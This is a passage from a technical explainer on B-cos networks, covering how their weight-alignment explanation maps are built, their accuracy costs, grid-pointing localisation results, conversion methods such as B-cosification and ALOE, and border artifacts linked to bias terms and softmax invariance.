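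The loss also falls when the logits of wrong classes become strongly negative, so a network could lower it by collecting evidence against the wrong classes instead of evidence for the right one. To discourage this, Böhle and colleagues add a fixed constant to every logit before computing the probabilities. With ten classes, a network output of zero then means a probability of 10%. The outputs for wrong classes can stay near zero without adding much to the loss, while the output for the correct class has to be large. The constant was not always enough on ImageNet, where they also changed the training targets.

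*COMIX* (2025), which builds a classifier on top of a B-cos network, states that the map aligns with the input when the output is high. The argument doesn't imply that the rows of W(x) for classes with low logits also align with the input.

Even if the last step holds, the weights align with whatever is specific to the class, which may not be the object. In the supplement to *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele show maps for the classes "gondola" and "golfcart" that include parts of the background. They consider this unsurprising, since the network was not trained to highlight only objects and the background helps raise the logit. They also found a unit that responded to watermarks and other text in the photographs. The 500 images with the highest outputs from this unit came from only a fraction of the 1,000 classes, so a watermark was useful evidence of the class.

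### Does alignment solve the distractor problem?

The weights an ordinary linear classifier learns for one class also depend on the other classes. Böhle and colleagues use two small two-dimensional classification problems to show how a B-cos unit differs. Both contain the same red cluster, but the other class lies in a different place in each. For a linear unit (B = 1), the best weights for recognising the red cluster differ greatly between the problems. As B rises, the best weights turn towards the red cluster, and for large B they are the same in both.

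*Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Böhle, 2024) calls such weights "angular prototypes". The unit assigns a point to the red class if the point lies in roughly the same direction as the weights, so the weights show what the red class looks like. The weights of B-cos units are themselves supposed to give the direction of the signal, which Kindermans and colleagues had to estimate from data after training.

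This works in the illustration because the red cluster has a direction of its own. The two-pixel example from the previous section is harder. Its first pixel is the signal s plus the distractor d, and its second pixel is d alone. The weights (1, −1) cancel the distractor, but the signal lies along (1, 0). The table shows the outputs of B-cos units with these two directions, with B = 2 and s fixed at 1.

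| Distractor d | Pixels | Weights along (1, −1) | Weights along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 0.14 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 11, 10 | 0.03 | 8.14 |

With B = 1, the first unit would output 0.71 in every row, whatever the distractor. With B = 2, its output shrinks as the distractor grows, because its weights are then almost at right angles to the input. Cancelling the distractor therefore no longer works well, and training is less likely to produce weights that do this.

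But the unit that points along the signal does not measure it either, because its output also rises with the distractor. For the pixels (2, 2), which contain no signal, it would output 1.41. Its outputs would therefore be worse than the linear classifier's, even though its contribution map would look perfect, with all the credit on the first pixel.

A deep network has many units and may be able to separate signal from distractor in another way. But the example shows that the B-cos unit penalizes cancellation without providing a replacement for it. If a task requires cancellation, we should expect either lower accuracy or weights that are not well aligned.

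### Normalisation, attention and position

A modern classifier contains operations other than weighted sums, and W(x) has to include those too. The map is exact only if no part of the network adds a constant.

Normalisation layers usually subtract an average from the network's activity, divide by its spread, multiply by a learned factor and add a learned constant. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues removed these layers to keep the pressure towards alignment and to keep the network linear for each image. But B-cos units weaken inputs that are not well aligned with their weights, so the signal could shrink to zero over many layers, which hindered training. To prevent this, they multiplied every layer's output by a fixed number, which they had to choose separately for each type of network.

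The 2023 version of the method brings back normalisation without biases. Böhle and colleagues treat the division by the spread as a scaling factor that depends on the image, like the cosine, and delete the learned constant. The layer can still subtract the average if it computes that average from the current image, because the average is then a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. Batch normalisation subtracts an average saved from training, which acts as a bias, so that step must be removed.

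To test how much the biases matter, small B-cos ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10 with the biases left in. With batch normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits, so a map of pixel contributions would have missed most of the reason why one class scored higher than the other. With layer normalisation, the biases did not seem to be decisive.

Attention needs no such repair. An attention layer computes

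output = A(X)·V·X

where X holds the patches, V is a learned matrix and A(X) contains the attention weights for this image. As described in the first section, A(X) counts as fixed for a given image, so A(X)·V becomes part of W(x). Böhle and colleagues leave the calculations inside the attention layer linear, because this gave the best results, and use a B-cos unit only for the step that combines the layer's outputs.

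The exactness of B-cos transformers fails for a different reason. Attention by itself takes no account of where a patch lies in the image, so transformers add a learned set of numbers, the positional embedding E, to the patches. The network then computes

y = W(X + E) = WX + WE

where W is the linear map for this image. The second term comes from the positions and not from the picture, and the contribution map omits it. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are therefore incomplete. They report that the embeddings did not make the explanations less interpretable in their experiments, but this is a different matter from whether the contributions sum to the logit.

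*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models and avoids the gap. It explains the output in terms of the sum of each word's embedding and its position's embedding, so the second term is included. The drawback is that a word's score mixes the effect of the word with the effect of its place in the sentence.

### Turning the map into a coloured picture

The best-known B-cos explanations are colour pictures rather than heatmaps. They show a bird or a cello on an empty background, much as if someone had cut it out of the photograph. The colours come from the weights in W(x), not from copying or masking the photograph.

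This is possible because of the way the network receives its images. Photographs normally have three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. B-cos networks use six, an encoding that began with the CoDA networks:

(r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b)

In the usual encoding, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and can contribute nothing to a logit, so networks trained for large outputs would favour bright areas. With the extra values, black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute, and every pixel's six values add up to 3. The length of the pixel's vector still varies, from about 1.73 for black and white to 1.22 for a medium grey, so greys can contribute somewhat less.

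The second problem is that different colours can share a direction when each pixel has only three values. Alignment makes the weights point in the same direction as the input but does not constrain their length, and direction alone cannot distinguish an almost black pixel such as (0.001, 0, 0) from pure red, (1, 0, 0). With six values, every colour has its own direction, so the weights at a pixel can be translated back into a colour.

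Böhle and colleagues make the picture for a class as follows:

1. They keep only those pixels whose contribution to the logit is positive.
2. At each of these pixels, they rescale the two weights for each colour so that they sum to 1. If the weights for r and 1−r are 0.03 and 0.01, for example, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the pixel gets a red value of 0.75.
3. They set the opacity according to the length of the pixel's weight vector. Pixels with the longest vectors (the top 0.1%) are fully opaque, and the rest are more transparent the shorter their vectors are.

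Because of the first step, the picture omits everything that counted against the class. In the first section's example, with contributions of 6 and −1.5, the second pixel would be blank. A blank area may therefore contain either no evidence or strong evidence against the class, and nobody can recover the logit from the picture, even though the map is exact. Opacity also shows the size of the weights rather than the contributions, and its scale differs for each image, so equally opaque areas in different pictures may not matter equally.

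Selecting only pixels with positive contributions also makes the picture look more like the photograph. Even random weights at these pixels would point slightly towards the pixels' true colours, because pixels whose weights pointed away would have made a negative contribution and been left out. Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the horses and cars in Böhle and colleagues' pictures for CIFAR-10 networks became much more recognisable as B rose from 1 to 2.5.

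### The cost in accuracy

On CIFAR-10, moderate values of B did not reduce accuracy. Böhle and colleagues tested networks in which each unit consists of two B-cos units and passes on the larger output (a MaxOut unit), which keeps the network non-linear even at B = 1. Accuracy was 93.5% at B = 1, peaked at 93.8% at B = 1.25, and fell to 92.4% at B = 2.5. A plain network with B = 2 and no other non-linearity reached 91.5%, close to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-20.

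ImageNet is the harder test. The figures below give the share of images for which the correct class had the highest logit, and the difference in percentage points from an ordinary network of the same design. "Long" training uses more passes through the data and more variation in the images.

| Network | Training | B-cos accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 75.9% | −0.2 |
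| DenseNet-121 | standard | 73.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | standard | 75.6% | −2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | long | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | long | 80.2% | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | long | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | standard | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| Vision transformer, base | standard | 74.4% | −0.9 |

The often-quoted accuracy loss of 0.2 points for ResNet-50 is the smallest among the convolutional networks. It grows to 1.4 points when both the B-cos and ordinary versions get the longer training, and it is larger still for ConvNeXt, a newer design. Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had carefully tuned the long training for ordinary ConvNeXt networks, and they expect similar tuning to help the B-cos versions. Small transformers lose a lot of accuracy, while large ones lose very little.

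They also compared the B-cos networks with standard training to ordinary networks trained without biases. Most of the deficits disappeared, and the B-cos ResNet-50 came out 2.4 points ahead. This suggests that the missing biases, rather than the B-cos units, cause much of the loss. But the comparison may unduly favor the B-cos networks, because some of the ordinary ones did surprisingly badly without biases, with ResNet-101 dropping from 77.4% to 70.1%. The networks of Hesse and colleagues lost far less accuracy without biases, although on a more lenient measure.

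The earlier version of the method sometimes needed a larger network to nearly match ordinary accuracy. Böhle and colleagues report that a B-cos DenseNet-121 with MaxOut units came within 0.1 points of the ordinary network's 74.4%, but it had 15.8 million parameters instead of 8.0 million. At about the same size as the ordinary network, it reached 73.2%.

### Measuring the alignment

The expected alignment can be tested by measuring the angles between inputs and weights in trained networks. Wang and colleagues did this for BERT, a language model, which they had converted to B-cos units and trained to detect hate speech. They ran 100 texts through versions with different values of B and computed the cosine between inputs and weights in every layer.

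Alignment was generally higher at B = 1.5 and B = 2.5 than at B = 1 or in the ordinary model, as expected from the argument. Neither 1.5 nor 2.5 was clearly better than the other. At B = 2.5, the best-aligned pairs of input and weights were better aligned than in any other version, but some pairs were very poorly aligned.

Wang and colleagues suggest that at high B some weights become so specialised in particular patterns that they fit other inputs badly. This is not necessarily a failure, because a unit that detects one kind of phrase should not align with a text that lacks it, and its low output means it adds little to the map. A more informative measurement would weight each pair by how much it contributes to the logit.

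However, raising B from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 73.6% and concentrated the explanations on fewer words. The model also relied more on misleading words. Of the test texts containing the word "black", 49% were labelled toxic. The ordinary model classified 53% of the texts containing this word as toxic, compared with 57% for the model with B = 1.5 and 74% for the model with B = 2.5. Stronger pressure to align can therefore make a model rely more on a shortcut, because a single word that often accompanies a class is an easy pattern to match.

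The evidence for alignment is less direct in image classifiers. Böhle and colleagues show that the pictures resemble the objects more closely and localisation scores increase as B rises. They do not report the cosines between weights and inputs layer by layer, so it is unclear how well the individual units of a B-cos image classifier align, and whether some align worse at high B, as some do in BERT.

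## Do the aligned maps fall on the object?

Researchers have mostly judged the maps of B-cos image classifiers by where they fall in the image. The usual test is the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced along with CoDA networks. It combines photographs of different classes into a mosaic, so each class's evidence has a correct location and nobody has to outline objects.

### How the grid pointing game works

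For convolutional networks on ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues run the test as follows:

1. Sort the photographs of each class by how confidently the network classifies them.
2. Pick nine classes at random for a 3×3 mosaic. For each class, take the most confidently classified photograph that no earlier mosaic has used. Build 500 mosaics in this way.
3. Give the network a whole mosaic and compute the contribution map for each of its nine classes.
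4. Smooth each map by averaging over squares of 15 by 15 pixels.
5. Discard the negative values and measure what share of the positive contribution lies in the cell of the class being explained.

The localisation score is the average of these shares:

share = positive contribution in the right cell / positive contribution in the whole mosaic

In a 2×2 mosaic of a cat, a bus, an ostrich and a cello, the map for "cat" might have a positive contribution of 6 in the cat's cell, 1 in the bus's, 1 in the ostrich's and none in the cello's. The score would then be 6/8, or 75%. Negative contributions in the cello's cell would not change it.

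Smoothing can change the score a lot. Suppose the cello's cell contains positive and negative contributions that alternate from pixel to pixel, with the positive ones adding up to +4 and the negative ones to −4. Without smoothing, the test would count the +4, and the score would fall to 6/12, or 50%. With smoothing, the two nearly cancel and the score stays close to 75%. The distractor's contributions of 2 and −2 in the two-pixel example would also cancel, so the score only partly reflects the fault that makes the maps of ordinary networks hard to read.

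A map that spreads its contributions evenly scores 1/n² on an n×n mosaic, as *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) notes, which is 11% for 3×3 and 25% for 2×2. Any map that looks the same for every class also averages exactly this score, because its shares in the different cells sum to 1. The invented map of squared pixel values from the first section would therefore do no better than chance. Attention Rollout, a method for transformers that multiplies the attention weights of all layers and ignores the class, also scores at chance, with 25% on 2×2 mosaics.

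### The scores of B-cos networks

On CIFAR-10, localisation improves markedly as B increases. The table shows some of Böhle and colleagues' ImageNet results. It compares the B-cos contribution map with Integrated Gradients, applied both to the same B-cos network and to an ordinary network of the same design.

| Network | Mosaic | B-cos map | Integrated Gradients, B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network |
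|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 3×3 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3×3 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 3×3 | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ResNet-50, long training | 3×3 | 86.2% | 45.2% | 27.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, long training | 3×3 | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Vision transformer, base | 2×2 | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| Same, with convolutional stem | 2×2 | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

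For ResNet-50, the B-cos map scores 63.3 points higher than Integrated Gradients does on the ordinary network. About half of that gap comes from the change of network, since Integrated Gradients itself improves from 26.9% to 57.5% on the B-cos network. Most other post-hoc methods also score higher on B-cos networks. This suggests that B-cos training changes how the network uses the mosaic, and that the B-cos map captures this better than Integrated Gradients does.

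Integrated Gradients is also a fairly weak baseline. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the activity of a late layer, localises much better, though still worse than the B-cos maps. Böhle and colleagues object that Grad-CAM explains only a fraction of the network. They add in the supplement to their 2022 paper that LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one picture, often localises well too, but that its scores vary a lot.

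Better classifiers don't always have better-placed maps. Longer training made the B-cos ResNet-50 more accurate but lowered its localisation from 90.2% to 86.2%.

The transformer scores are not directly comparable with the others. The early layers of convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods, which are mostly the same in a mosaic as in an ordinary photograph. A transformer's attention connects every patch with every other from the start, so a mosaic is a much more unusual input for it. Böhle and colleagues therefore move a window the size of one photograph across the mosaic, in steps of half its width, and apply the transformer to each window. This takes a lot of computation, so they use 2×2 mosaics, where chance is 25%. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that explanation methods generally do worse on 3×3 mosaics than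 on 2×2 ones.

Adding a stem of four convolutional layers before the attention layers raised the base transformer's score by 11.9 points. Böhle and colleagues suggest that without the stem, the first attention layers mix patches that look alike but belong to different things.

### Converting a trained network

All of these B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for the largest models. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead start from an ordinary trained network and show that it is already close to a B-cos network with B = 1.

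The first step is to make the network accept six colour values per pixel instead of three, by adding the inverted values 1−r, 1−g and 1−b. Classifiers usually subtract the average from each colour value and divide by its spread. After this rescaling, the value for 1−r is the negative of the value for r, so a weight of 0.8 on red can be replaced by 0.4 on red and −0.4 on inverted red. If the rescaled red value is 0.5, the old weight gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the new pair gives 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.4. The network's output is unchanged, but its weights can now be turned into a colour picture.

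The converted network keeps its ReLUs and the original lengths of its weights. B-cos units normally rescale their weights to length 1, but this has no effect if a normalisation layer follows, and skipping it worked well in practice.

The next two changes do alter the output. Arya and colleagues set B to 2 and remove all the biases, and then train the network further on its original task. Their experiments with ResNet-18 show how much each change matters:

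| Version of ResNet-18 | B | Biases | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | yes | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| Converted | 1 | no | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| Converted | 2 | yes | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Converted | 2 | no | 71.5% | 87.6% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 2 | no | 68.5% | 87.4% |

Neither change helps much alone. Removing the biases makes the map exact but leaves it poorly localised. Raising B while keeping the biases helps somewhat more, but the map still doesn't account for part of the logit. With both changes, localisation matches that of a B-cos network trained from scratch. The extra training probably explains some of the higher accuracy, since even the version with B = 1 improved.

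Converting ordinary networks to B-cos networks raised the localisation of the linear map by 32.7 to 71.0 points. Across 12 networks, the converted versions were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and reached the same accuracy about five times faster. Five were also more accurate than the ordinary networks they came from. But a ResNet-50 that started from stronger weights fell from 80.9% to 77.3%, so conversion can still reduce the accuracy of a well-trained network.

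### Learning from a teacher

The conversion works less well for recent vision transformers. SigLIP2, a Google model trained to match images with text, reaches 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier trained on its features, but only 75.1% after B-cosification. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALOE, a method that closes most of this gap.

ALOE makes a B-cos copy of the original model, the student, and trains it to produce the same features as the original, the teacher, which stays fixed. The "alignment" in its name refers to this match between the features of two models, not to the match between weights and inputs. Training needs pictures but no labels. For each picture, it minimises

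loss = [1 − cos(E_S, E_T)] + Σ [1 − cos(h_S, h_T)] + α Σ (‖W_T‖ − ‖W_S‖)²

The first term compares the student's final description of the whole picture (E_S) with the teacher's (E_T). The second compares their descriptions of individual patches (h) at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network, averaged over the patches. The third penalizes student weights that are much longer or shorter than the teacher's, and α sets the strength of this penalty.

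Comparing features at all three depths, instead of using the first comparison alone, raised the SigLIP2 student's average accuracy on ten datasets from 75.5% to 85.4%. The loss does not reward well-placed maps, so any improvement in localisation has to come from the B-cos units and the lack of bias terms.

For the base-size SigLIP2 model, the student's accuracy on ImageNet is 83.8%, and the teacher's is 84.2%. (Another table in the same paper lists 83.67% and 84.24%.) When trained on only about 150,000 images, 1% of the full training set, the student still reached 83.3%.

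The paper also gives two different localisation scores for this student. The main text reports 84.2%, compared with 54.4% for AttnLRP (a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers) applied to the teacher. The appendix reports 81.04%, as does the official conference supplement of *ALign Once to Explain*. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the paper's charts show a gain of 26.6 points over AttnLRP. That matches 81.04 − 54.43, while 84.2% would make the gain 29.8 points. The teacher's accuracy is 84.20% and appears in the same row of the appendix table, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

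The corrected score is still a large improvement. On 2×2 mosaics, the students of all eight teachers scored between 77.8% and 82.7%, 16 to 30 points higher than AttnLRP on the teachers. Maser and colleagues describe the localisation as competitive with B-cosification's, so ALOE's main advantage over that older conversion method is its accuracy.

Changing the network also helped other explanation methods, as it had with the earlier B-cos networks. Integrated Gradients and two attention-based methods gained up to about 30 points when Maser and colleagues applied them to students instead of teachers. AttnLRP, which already scored fairly well, mostly did not improve.

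### Which maps people prefer

Maser and colleagues also asked 41 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to compare explanations of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta. Each person saw 50 photographs, each shown with the predicted class and two heatmaps from methods drawn at random out of six. They chose the heatmap that best helped them understand the prediction.

From these choices, Maser and colleagues estimated a strength for each method using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that method A beats method B depends only on the difference between their strengths a and b:

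P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The B-cos map of the ALOE student had a strength of 0.97 and Integrated Gradients had 0.41, so the B-cos map has a 64% chance of winning against Integrated Gradients. The table shows the reported win rates next to the localisation scores for the same size of DINOv3. Maser and colleagues do not report a localisation score for LIME.

| Compared method | Win rate of the B-cos map | Localisation of the compared method |
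|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 63.5% | 36.2% |
| AttnLRP | 70.2% | 62.0% |
| CheferCAM | 74.5% | 34.4% |
| LeGrad | 82.6% | 33.7% |
| LIME | 85.3% | – |

People preferred the B-cos map to every alternative, but its lead over Integrated Gradients was moderate and the published results have no margins of error. The study's published example shows heatmaps in two colours, one for positive and one for negative contributions, so the preference probably does not depend on the colourful B-cos pictures.

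However, preferences did not follow localisation closely. Participants preferred Integrated Gradients to AttnLRP, even though AttnLRP put far more of its contribution in the right cell. Their choices may not reflect faithfulness either, since someone who knows the prediction is "toucan" may well choose the heatmap that looks most like a toucan, whatever the model relied on.

### What a high grid score leaves open

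A high score in the grid pointing game shows that a map distinguishes classes, but not that it falls on the object, because the game treats all positions within a cell alike. For example, the classifier from the first section that recognised wolves by the snow could produce a "wolf" map that lies entirely on the snow. This map would score 100% on a mosaic with no snow in the other cells. A map that covered the wolf's whole cell evenly would also score 100%.

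The test is easier because it uses the photographs that the network classifies most confidently. We can therefore learn little from it about difficult photographs and nothing about mistakes, where people most need an explanation. The test also selects photographs separately for each network, so two networks may be tested on different mosaics.

The mosaics are unlike anything in the training data, and the test relies on the network treating each cell much as it would treat the photograph alone. When it doesn't, the test can penalise a map for correctly showing that one cell affected the logit for another cell's class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, which Böhle co-wrote, shows a mosaic with two dogs of different breeds. The network classifies each dog correctly on its own, but in the mosaic, features of one dog affect the logit for the other.

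Böhle and colleagues found signs of this in their own results. When they kept only the 11,300 or so pixels with the largest contributions, about 2.5% of a mosaic, the B-cos maps' localisation scores rose further. The largest contributions were therefore consistently in the right cell, and many small ones elsewhere had lowered the score. Those small contributions may be part of the network's real calculation, so removing them can improve the score while making the explanation less complete.

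Outside the mosaics, some maps clearly miss the object. Maser and colleagues show diffuse maps for photographs of a missile, a holster and an upright piano, among others, and suggest that the model relies on the background there. They argue that such maps could reveal a shortcut in the model rather than a failure of the explanation. This is possible, but no map can count against the method if those that miss the object are treated as discoveries about the model and the rest as successes. Deciding between the two explanations requires changing the picture and observing the output, as in pixel-deletion tests.

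### Comparing the maps with boxes and outlines

A more direct test uses photographs in which people have drawn a box around the object. The energy pointing game, which *How to Probe* (2025) uses alongside the mosaics, measures the share of a map's positive contribution that falls inside that box. The score expected by chance depends on the size of the box, so 50% is excellent for a small object and poor for one that fills most of the picture.

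Arya and colleagues used this test on a B-cosified version of CLIP, an earlier model that matches pictures with text. They took photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection in which objects are marked, and explained the similarity between each photograph and a phrase such as "A photo of a cow". The B-cosified model's maps fell on the objects more than the ordinary model's linear maps did, and somewhat more than Grad-CAM's. But the scores were roughly 35% to 60%, far below the near-perfect scores that converted convolutional networks got on mosaics.

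They got the best scores by explaining something slightly different. CLIP's last layer combines features from many parts of the picture into one description. Arya and colleagues replaced this combination with a weighted sum in which the features most similar to the phrase count most:

weight of feature i = cos(phrase, feature i)^p

As p increases, the explanation concentrates more on the best-matching features, and the maps become sharper and fall on the object more often. But they explain a new quantity that already gives more weight to the parts of the picture resembling the phrase, rather than the description CLIP itself would use.

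The resolution of a map can also affect such comparisons. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examined the classic pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the object. It used ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, but did not test B-cos networks. Coarse maps often have hundreds or thousands of pixels tied for the highest value, and the usual software counts a hit if any of them touches the object. When the test used a randomly chosen tied pixel instead, LIME and a similar method lost most of their advantage. With all maps at the same coarse resolution, the leading methods' scores were closer together, and Grad-CAM was among the best for ResNet-50.

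The results for B-cos networks are much weaker on medical images. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia and compared their maps with boxes around the affected areas. For a B-cos ResNet-50, 24.1% of the positive contribution fell inside the boxes. This is about twice the share for an evenly spread map, since the boxes cover 11.65% of the image area. The paper's discussion states that over half of the "high-confidence activations" were inside the boxes, but every share in its results tables is below 25%.

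The overlap between map and box, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover, averaged only 4.7%. This measure gives detailed maps low scores even when they are well placed. A map that marked a tenth of the box and nothing outside it would score 10%. Changing how the network shrinks its internal images, to remove a grid pattern from the maps, raised the overlap to about 10%, but the share of positive contribution inside the boxes fell slightly, to between 20% and 21%.

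Independent evidence is scarce. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics developed both B-cos networks and the grid pointing game, and they wrote or co-wrote every paper that reports these B-cos scores, including the X-ray study, done with colleagues in Mannheim.

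## Why do some exact maps highlight image edges or grids?

In some B-cos networks, most of the positive contributions lie along the border of the photograph, whatever it shows. In others, a regular grid covers the map. These maps are still exact, because the contributions sum to the logit. The border pattern comes from how the network learns, and the grid comes from how it shrinks its feature maps.

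### Biases that return through the border

As described earlier, Böhle and colleagues trained small B-cos ResNets with the biases left in, to see how much of the gap between the two highest logits, y₁ and y₂, came from the biases. If b₁ and b₂ are the parts of these logits that come from biases, then

bias share = (b₁ − b₂) / (y₁ − y₂)

For example, if the logits are 5 and 3, the lead is 2. If the biases account for 1.5 of that, their share is 75%, and the pixels account for only a quarter of the lead.

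The biases made up most of the top class's lead with both batch normalisation and instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of each image separately. With position normalisation, which works on one image position at a time, the biases seemed to add more to the second-place class's score than to the top class's, so the lead from the pixels alone was larger than the actual lead.

Removing the biases makes the map complete, but some networks then learned to use the image border as a replacement. Every photograph has a border, so a unit that detects it gives much the same output for every image, as a bias would. Convolutional layers usually pad the image with zeros, which probably makes the border easy to detect. Böhle and colleagues call this replacement an implicit bias and show it in a ResNet-18, where the top edge of the photograph raised the logits of all classes and the object's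 features then seemed to lower the logits of the wrong ones.

An invented example with three classes illustrates the effect on the map. The photograph shows a cat, and only the border and the cat's pixels contribute.

| Class | Border | Cat's pixels | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Dog | 6 | −12 | −6 |
| Bus | 6 | −12 | −6 |

A network can classify a cat image correctly, with each class's pixel contributions summing exactly to its score, even though the map for "cat" highlights only a strip along the border and leaves the cat blank. In that case, the cat's pixels determine the outcome by lowering the scores for "dog" and "bus", which the map for "cat" doesn't show.

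Subtracting the average of the three rows makes the cat visible again. In that average, the border contributes 6 and the cat's pixels contribute −8, which gives a logit of −2.

| Class | Border | Cat's pixels | Logit minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Dog | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Bus | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The same correction works on a real network. The network's output is linear for each image, so subtracting the mean logit is the same as subtracting the mean row of W(x). When Böhle and colleagues did this for the ResNet-18, the border disappeared and the maps showed the objects.

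However, the corrected map's contributions sum to 8, not to the cat's logit of 6, because the map explains why "cat" scored higher than the average class. B-cos networks give each class a separate probability, which depends on the class's own logit. If blanking out the border removed its contribution and changed nothing else, the cat's logit would fall from 6 to 0. With a plain sigmoid (the function that turns one logit into one probability), its probability would fall from 99.8% to 50%. The other two logits would fall by the same amount, so "cat" would still win. The original map therefore correctly shows that the border affects the network's confidence, even though the cat determines which class wins, as the corrected map shows.

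### Why the loss encourages border evidence

Böhle and colleagues suspect that the cause is the binary cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the logits for the wrong classes are very negative. On ImageNet, a photograph has one right class and 999 wrong ones, so the network can reduce its loss by using the object to lower the 999 wrong logits and the border to keep the right one high.

The constant described earlier turns an output of zero into a probability of 1/C for C classes. This reduces the incentive but does not remove it. With 1,000 classes, a wrong class with an output of zero adds about 0.001 to the loss. Together, 999 such classes add about 1, and the network can still remove nearly all of that by making their logits negative.

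To remedy this, they change the target probability for a wrong class from the usual 0 to 1/C, which is 0.001 on ImageNet. The table shows the loss for one wrong class under each target.

| Probability given to the wrong class | Loss with target 0 | Loss with target 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0146 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0093 |

A lower probability always means a lower loss when the target is 0, but with a target of 0.001 the loss is lowest when the probability is exactly 0.001. This corresponds to an output of zero, and pushing the logit below that point increases the loss. Border evidence for every class also becomes a disadvantage, because the network would have to cancel it exactly in all 999 wrong classes.

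A ResNet-18 trained with the new targets had maps that concentrated on the object, with no need to subtract the mean. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures. Böhle and colleagues used the new targets in all their ImageNet experiments, so the high localisation scores in the previous section depend on these targets as well as on the B-cos units.

### What a softmax leaves undetermined

Most ordinary classifiers compute their probabilities with a softmax, which divides each class's exponential by the sum over all classes:

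p_c = e^(y_c) / Σ e^(y_j)

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by the same number, so no probability changes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can be any function g(x) of the image. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g:

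∇(y_c + g) = ∇y_c + ∇g

Someone could choose g to make the gradient of any one logit look like almost anything without changing any predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients mean nothing on their own, and they list their own earlier method, FullGrad, among the methods that rely on them.

In the tables for the cat photograph, for example, the logits 6, −6 and −6 give the same softmax probabilities as 8, −4 and −4, so training with a softmax does not favor the network that shows the cat over the one that shows the border.

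A sigmoid loss differs between the two networks because it is computed separately for each logit, but this does not guarantee a readable map. With targets of 1 and 0 and no added constant, the total loss is about 0.007 for the network that relies on the border and 0.037 for the one that doesn't, so minimizing the loss favors the network with the less readable map. Böhle and colleagues found their border maps in networks trained with this kind of loss.

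Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, exploited the fact that adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. In a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, they summed the activity at the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze", while maps of the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the alteration, because the loss does not depend on it.

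Lerma and Lucas distinguish this from cases like the horse classifier in the first section, where a heatmap on the copyright tag correctly reveals a fault in the model. Their altered network classifies exactly as before, so its corner heatmaps, though they describe the logit correctly, don't show which parts of the image it uses to tell classes apart. Showing that requires explaining something other than the logit.

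The same reasoning applies to tests that blank out pixels and record the fall in a logit. In the cat example, blanking the border would lower the logit from 6 to 0 without changing any softmax probability. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise recording changes in probability or accuracy instead.

Explaining the probability, as Lerma and Lucas recommend, has a drawback that the first section mentioned: the explanation fades when the classifier is confident. The gradient of the log-probability shows why:

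∇ log p_c = ∇y_c − Σ p_j ∇y_j

The second term is an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. If p_c is nearly 1, this average is almost the same as ∇y_c, so the two nearly cancel. The corrected maps subtract the plain mean instead, which gives every class the same weight. This also removes any shift shared by all classes, but a confident prediction doesn't erase the map.

If the gradients could be anything, it is odd that those of ordinary networks have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what the images in each class look like, although they are not trained to do so. To test this, they added a training term that improves this image model. The gradients of an 18-layer ResNet became more structured and more useful as explanations, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.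 Making the image model worse had the opposite effect on the gradients.

### Retraining only the last layer

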